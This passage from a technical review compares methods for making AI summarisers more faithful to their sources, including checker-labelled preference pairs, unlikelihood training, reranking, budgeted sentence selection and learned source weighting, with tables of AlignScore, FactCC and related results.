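| XSum | GPT-J | 59.7 | – | 75.8 |
| XSum | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 86.1 | – | 88.7 |
| XSum | DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 82.5 | – | 83.2 |
| TL;DR | BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 |
| TL;DR | GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 |
| TL;DR | LLaMA-3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 |
| TL;DR | DeepSeek-R1 7B (distilled) | 89.1 | – | 90.9 |

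BART, with 406 million parameters, ended up performing as well as the much larger LLaMA on XSum. But BART, unlike LLaMA, had already been trained to imitate XSum's mostly unfaithful reference summaries, so part of its gain may come from undoing what it learned from them.

Scores from FactCC, another checker, also rose in all eight cases, while ROUGE-L fell in all eight. AlignScore is only partly independent of SummaC, because the two estimate entailment in similar ways. Ramprasad and Wallace had found that the same kinds of empty phrase raised both scores.

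Training on general human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models tested. Ye and colleagues suggest that annotators who judge overall quality often overlook factual errors.

#### One checker or two

The next table shows how AlignScore changed with different labels, using the top two beam search results as pairs.

| Model and dataset | Before | SBERTScore only | SummaC only | Both, all pairs | Both, agreed pairs |
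|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BART, XSum | 61.9 | 71.4 | 79.7 | 78.5 | 86.6 |
| LLaMA, XSum | 86.1 | 85.0 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek, TL;DR | 89.1 | 88.7 | 85.6 | 89.2 | 90.9 |
| GPT-J, TL;DR | 89.6 | 92.9 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 93.7 |

Across all models, datasets and types of pair, 13 of the 32 runs with a single checker ended with a lower score than the starting model, while none of the runs with two checkers did. The filter was less consistent, raising the score in 11 of 16 comparisons and lowering it in five.

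Without the filter, a disputed pair can appear in the training data in both orders. The combined loss for that pair is lowest at $d = 0$, so training pulls the two summaries back towards their original relative probability. Disputed pairs therefore mostly keep the model from changing, which may explain why leaving them in sometimes did no harm.

#### What a language-model judge preferred

Ye and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to compare the overall quality of summaries of 500 sources from each dataset. It chose the starting model's summaries more often in seven of the eight comparisons, and the newly trained models' win rates ranged from 39.0% to 51.4%. It also favoured summaries from models trained on human preferences. Most of its explanations cited the greater detail in the summaries it chose.

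The new summaries omitted some details to reduce the risk of error, as also happened with entailment rewards. Ye and colleagues report neither summary lengths nor human ratings, so it isn't clear how much of the AlignScore gain came from these omissions.

They also report no results for reinforcement learning with their checkers' scores as the reward. In their early trials, it needed both a large summariser and a large checker, which took a great deal of computation. Otherwise the summariser often lost abilities it had before training (catastrophic forgetting). They never saw this with preference pairs. That is a practical argument for their method, but it doesn't show which approach produces more faithful summaries when both train successfully.

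### Pairs labelled by a rule

Preference pairs can be built without a checker. In *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) always labelled the beam search summary as better and a randomly sampled one as worse. Earlier research had found that beam search gives more faithful summaries on average.

The rule can't detect an unsupported detail if the model assigns it high probability. If a model has learned from XSum to add job titles, beam search may include one, and the rule will then reward it.

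The table compares versions of GPT-J on TL;DR. It uses summaries from greedy decoding because the models' response rates under beam search ranged from 67% to 100%.

| Training | AlignScore | FactCC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Imitation of references | 83.5 | 53.5 |
| Human preferences, PPO | 75.9 | 47.5 |
| Human preferences, direct optimisation | 82.6 | 54.1 |
| Imitation of its own beam search summaries | 82.0 | 64.5 |
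| Rule-based pairs | 86.8 | 59.4 |

The two checkers give conflicting results on whether the rejected summaries helped. Training on the pairs led to better scores on AlignScore than imitating the beam search summaries alone, but worse scores on FactCC.

The rows for human preferences come close to comparing reinforcement learning with direct optimisation. Both methods used the preferences that Stiennon and colleagues collected, and direct optimisation scored higher on both checkers. But Choi and colleagues used a PPO model that other developers had trained, so differences in training could explain the gap. The labels also reflected overall quality rather than whether the source supported the summary.

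Ye and colleagues tested the rule with BART on XSum, starting from an AlignScore of 61.9. When each pair contained a beam search summary and a random one, training on the rule's labels raised the score to 66.4, and training on labels from their two checkers raised it to 72.0. When the pairs contained a greedy summary instead of a random one, the rule's labels lowered the score to 36.3, while the checkers' labels raised it to 86.1. Greedy summaries are nearly as faithful as beam search ones on average, so the rule mislabels many of these pairs.

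### Lowering the probability of unsupported phrases

A preference pair doesn't identify which words are wrong. Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o's marks on unsupported phrases, which they call spans, to penalise only those words. Their training set contained about 112,000 summaries by four small models. The baseline imitated only the summaries without marks, and three other methods also learned from the marked ones:

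- **Gradient ascent** reverses the imitation loss for the marked tokens.
- **Unlikelihood training** adds $-\log(1-p)$ for each marked token, where $p$ is the token's probability.
- **Task vector negation** trains one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's parameter changes to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

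The unlikelihood loss for a token falls from 2.30 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.01$, and lowering $p$ further barely reduces it. Gradient ascent instead minimises $\log p$, which keeps falling without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Gradient ascent helped only when unfaithful summaries had a weight of 0.01, and larger weights could destroy the model's ability to write coherent text, whereas unlikelihood training still worked with a weight of 0.7.

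| Llama-3.1-8B on SAMSum | GPT-4o consistency rating (out of 5) | AlignScore |
|---|---:|---:|
| Faithful summaries only | 4.58 | 0.900 |
| With gradient ascent | 4.64 | 0.918 |
| With unlikelihood training | 4.75 | 0.918 |
| With task vector negation | 4.76 | 0.928 |

In one chat, Robert offers to collect balloons and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The baseline summary said that Robert would provide the address, while the model trained with unlikelihood correctly wrote that he asked for it.

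This is a fair test of adding unfaithful examples to filtered imitation, though the gains are modest. GPT-4o labelled the training data and also gave one of the scores. Huang and colleagues didn't validate its labels or compare their methods with direct preference optimisation.

### Choosing the best of several summaries

Reranking leaves the summariser unchanged and picks one of several summaries it has generated. *FactReranker* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) applied this to chest X-ray reports. BART generated ten candidate summaries of each report's findings, and a second model predicted which facts the radiologist's summary would contain. The system then chose the candidate whose facts best matched the prediction.

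| Method | RadGraph score |
|---|---:|
| Most probable candidate | 44.3 |
| Candidate closest to the facts in the findings | 38.2 |
| Candidate closest to the predicted facts | 53.2 |
| Best candidate, chosen with the reference | 60.1 |

Delbrouck and colleagues' summariser, trained by reinforcement learning on RadGraph, scored 48.2. Xie and colleagues took that figure from the earlier work and didn't rerank that system's summaries. RadGraph measures agreement with the radiologist's summary, so the comparison doesn't show which method adds less unsupported content.

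Choosing the candidate closest to the source's facts did worse than not reranking. The overlap score was an F1, which penalises every fact the summary leaves out. If the findings contain 20 facts, a summary with three facts, all supported, scores 6/23, or 0.26, while one with eight facts, two of them invented, scores 12/28, or 0.43. A score for support should use precision and leave coverage to a separate score.

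### Selecting supported sentences within a budget

The best candidate may still contain an unsupported sentence. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, therefore built a new summary from the sentences of 12 candidates. Each sentence $i$ gets a score $u_i$ that combines its coverage of the source, measured with ROUGE, and its support, measured with MiniCheck. If $R_{ij}$ is the similarity between two sentences, the general goal is to choose a set $A$ of at most $B$ sentences that maximises

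$$
\sum_{i \in A} u_i - \alpha \sum_{\substack{i,j \in A \\ i<j}} R_{ij}
$$

where $\alpha$ sets the penalty for repetition. The main version replaces this penalty with another measure of diversity. The system then puts the chosen sentences in the order of the source passages they most resemble.

Like Refresh, this method ranks sentences and keeps a few. Refresh chose among source sentences and learned its ranking from overlap with reference summaries, whereas this method checks generated sentences against the source.

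The table shows results with a limit of three sentences. Multi-News contains groups of articles about the same event, and PRIMERA is a summariser built for such groups. FaithLens is another support checker. ROUGE-Lsum is a version of ROUGE-L calculated sentence by sentence.

| Dataset and model | Method | Words | AlignScore | Summaries with every sentence supported (FaithLens) | ROUGE-Lsum |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
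| CNN/DailyMail, BART | Direct | 53.4 | 91.7 | 99.2% | 40.4 |
| CNN/DailyMail, BART | Selected | 62.8 | 94.8 | 99.7% | 36.1 |
| Multi-News, PRIMERA | Direct | 74.9 | 47.7 | 75.7% | 30.4 |
| Multi-News, PRIMERA | Selected | 72.0 | 77.7 | 93.7% | 24.8 |

Shorter summaries can't explain these gains, because the lengths are similar on Multi-News and the selected summaries are longer on CNN/DailyMail. The MiniCheck score rose even more on Multi-News, from 57.6 to 92.3, but MiniCheck was also used to select the sentences.

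In a blind test on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, student annotators preferred the selected summary in 61 cases and the direct one in 26. They rated the selected summaries higher for consistency with the source (4.47 out of 5 against 4.03) and slightly lower for coherence. Only one person judged each pair, so the test can't measure agreement between annotators. The small loss of coherence is unsurprising, since a sentence taken from one candidate may depend on a sentence that the system left out.

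Wang and colleagues also compared their method with systems that rerank whole summaries, but those systems were trained to favour ROUGE or similar scores. A fairer baseline would pick the whole candidate summary with the best MiniCheck score. Without that comparison, we don't know how much recombining sentences helps.

Selection limits how far a flawed checker can distort the output. Choosing among 12 random samples can make any error at most 12 times as common. An error that fools the checker but appears only once in a million summaries would therefore stay rare, while reinforcement learning could make it common. But selection can't supply a fact missing from every candidate, and the system has to write and check 12 summaries for every new source.

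### Learning how much weight the source gets

Reinforcement learning can also train a small controller while the language model stays fixed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SARA*, combine three sets of scores for the next token, which the model produces from the full source, from key sentences extracted from it, and from no source at all. If these scores are $\ell_x$, $\ell_k$ and $\ell_\varnothing$, the combined score is

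$$
(1+a)\,(b\,\ell_x + c\,\ell_k) - a\,\ell_\varnothing, \qquad b + c = 1
$$

Subtracting $\ell_\varnothing$ favours words that the source makes more likely. For an article about Taronga Zoo, suppose "Sydney" scores 2.0 with or without the source, while "Taronga" scores 1.8 with it and 0 without. If we use only the full source and set $a = 0.5$, "Sydney" stays at 2.0 and "Taronga" rises to 2.7.

A small network sets $a$, $b$ and $c$ for each token and learns from a reward that adds ROUGE to the score of a checker, FactKB. For GPT-Neo on CNN/DailyMail, the FactKB score was 70.5 with ordinary generation and 84.8 with the best fixed weights. Learned weights raised it only to 85.2, so reinforcement learning added little. Even this small advantage is uncertain because the reward included FactKB.

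### Relying on task accuracy instead

Some developers leave out the support signal. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (Ahmed, Qin and Huang, 2026) describes a system at Meta that detects misleading advertisements. One model summarises the advertisement and the web page it links to, and another decides from the summaries alone whether the advertisement is misleading. The summariser is trained using GRPO with a KL penalty, and the reward is 1 if the decision is correct and 0 if not.

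The design allows for a faithfulness reward, but Ahmed and colleagues set its weight to zero because they found that accuracy and the KL penalty kept the summaries faithful. They report no measurement of faithfulness to support this. The reward penalises an invented detail only if it leads to a wrong decision.

### Fair and missing comparisons

| Comparison | What the methods shared | Main limitation |
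|---|---|---|
| Filtering and reinforcement learning (Roit and colleagues) | Classifier, dataset, model size and human raters | 100 rated articles |
| Two checkers and a fixed rule (Ye and colleagues) | BART, XSum and the type of pair | No human ratings |
| Imitation with and without unfaithful phrases (Huang and colleagues) | Model and faithful summaries | GPT-4o supplied labels and scores |
| PPO and direct optimisation (Choi and colleagues) | Human preference data | Different developers, and labels for general quality |
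| Reranking and reinforcement learning (Xie and colleagues) | Dataset and RadGraph score | Different systems, and a score based on references |

The main missing evidence is a test that compares preference pairs with reinforcement learning using the same starting model, support checkers and computing budget. The test would need human ratings of support and a count of the key facts each summary keeps, since both methods can raise a checker's score by leaving details out. A further test could apply sentence selection to a model already trained by reinforcement learning, to see whether selection removes errors that the reward missed.
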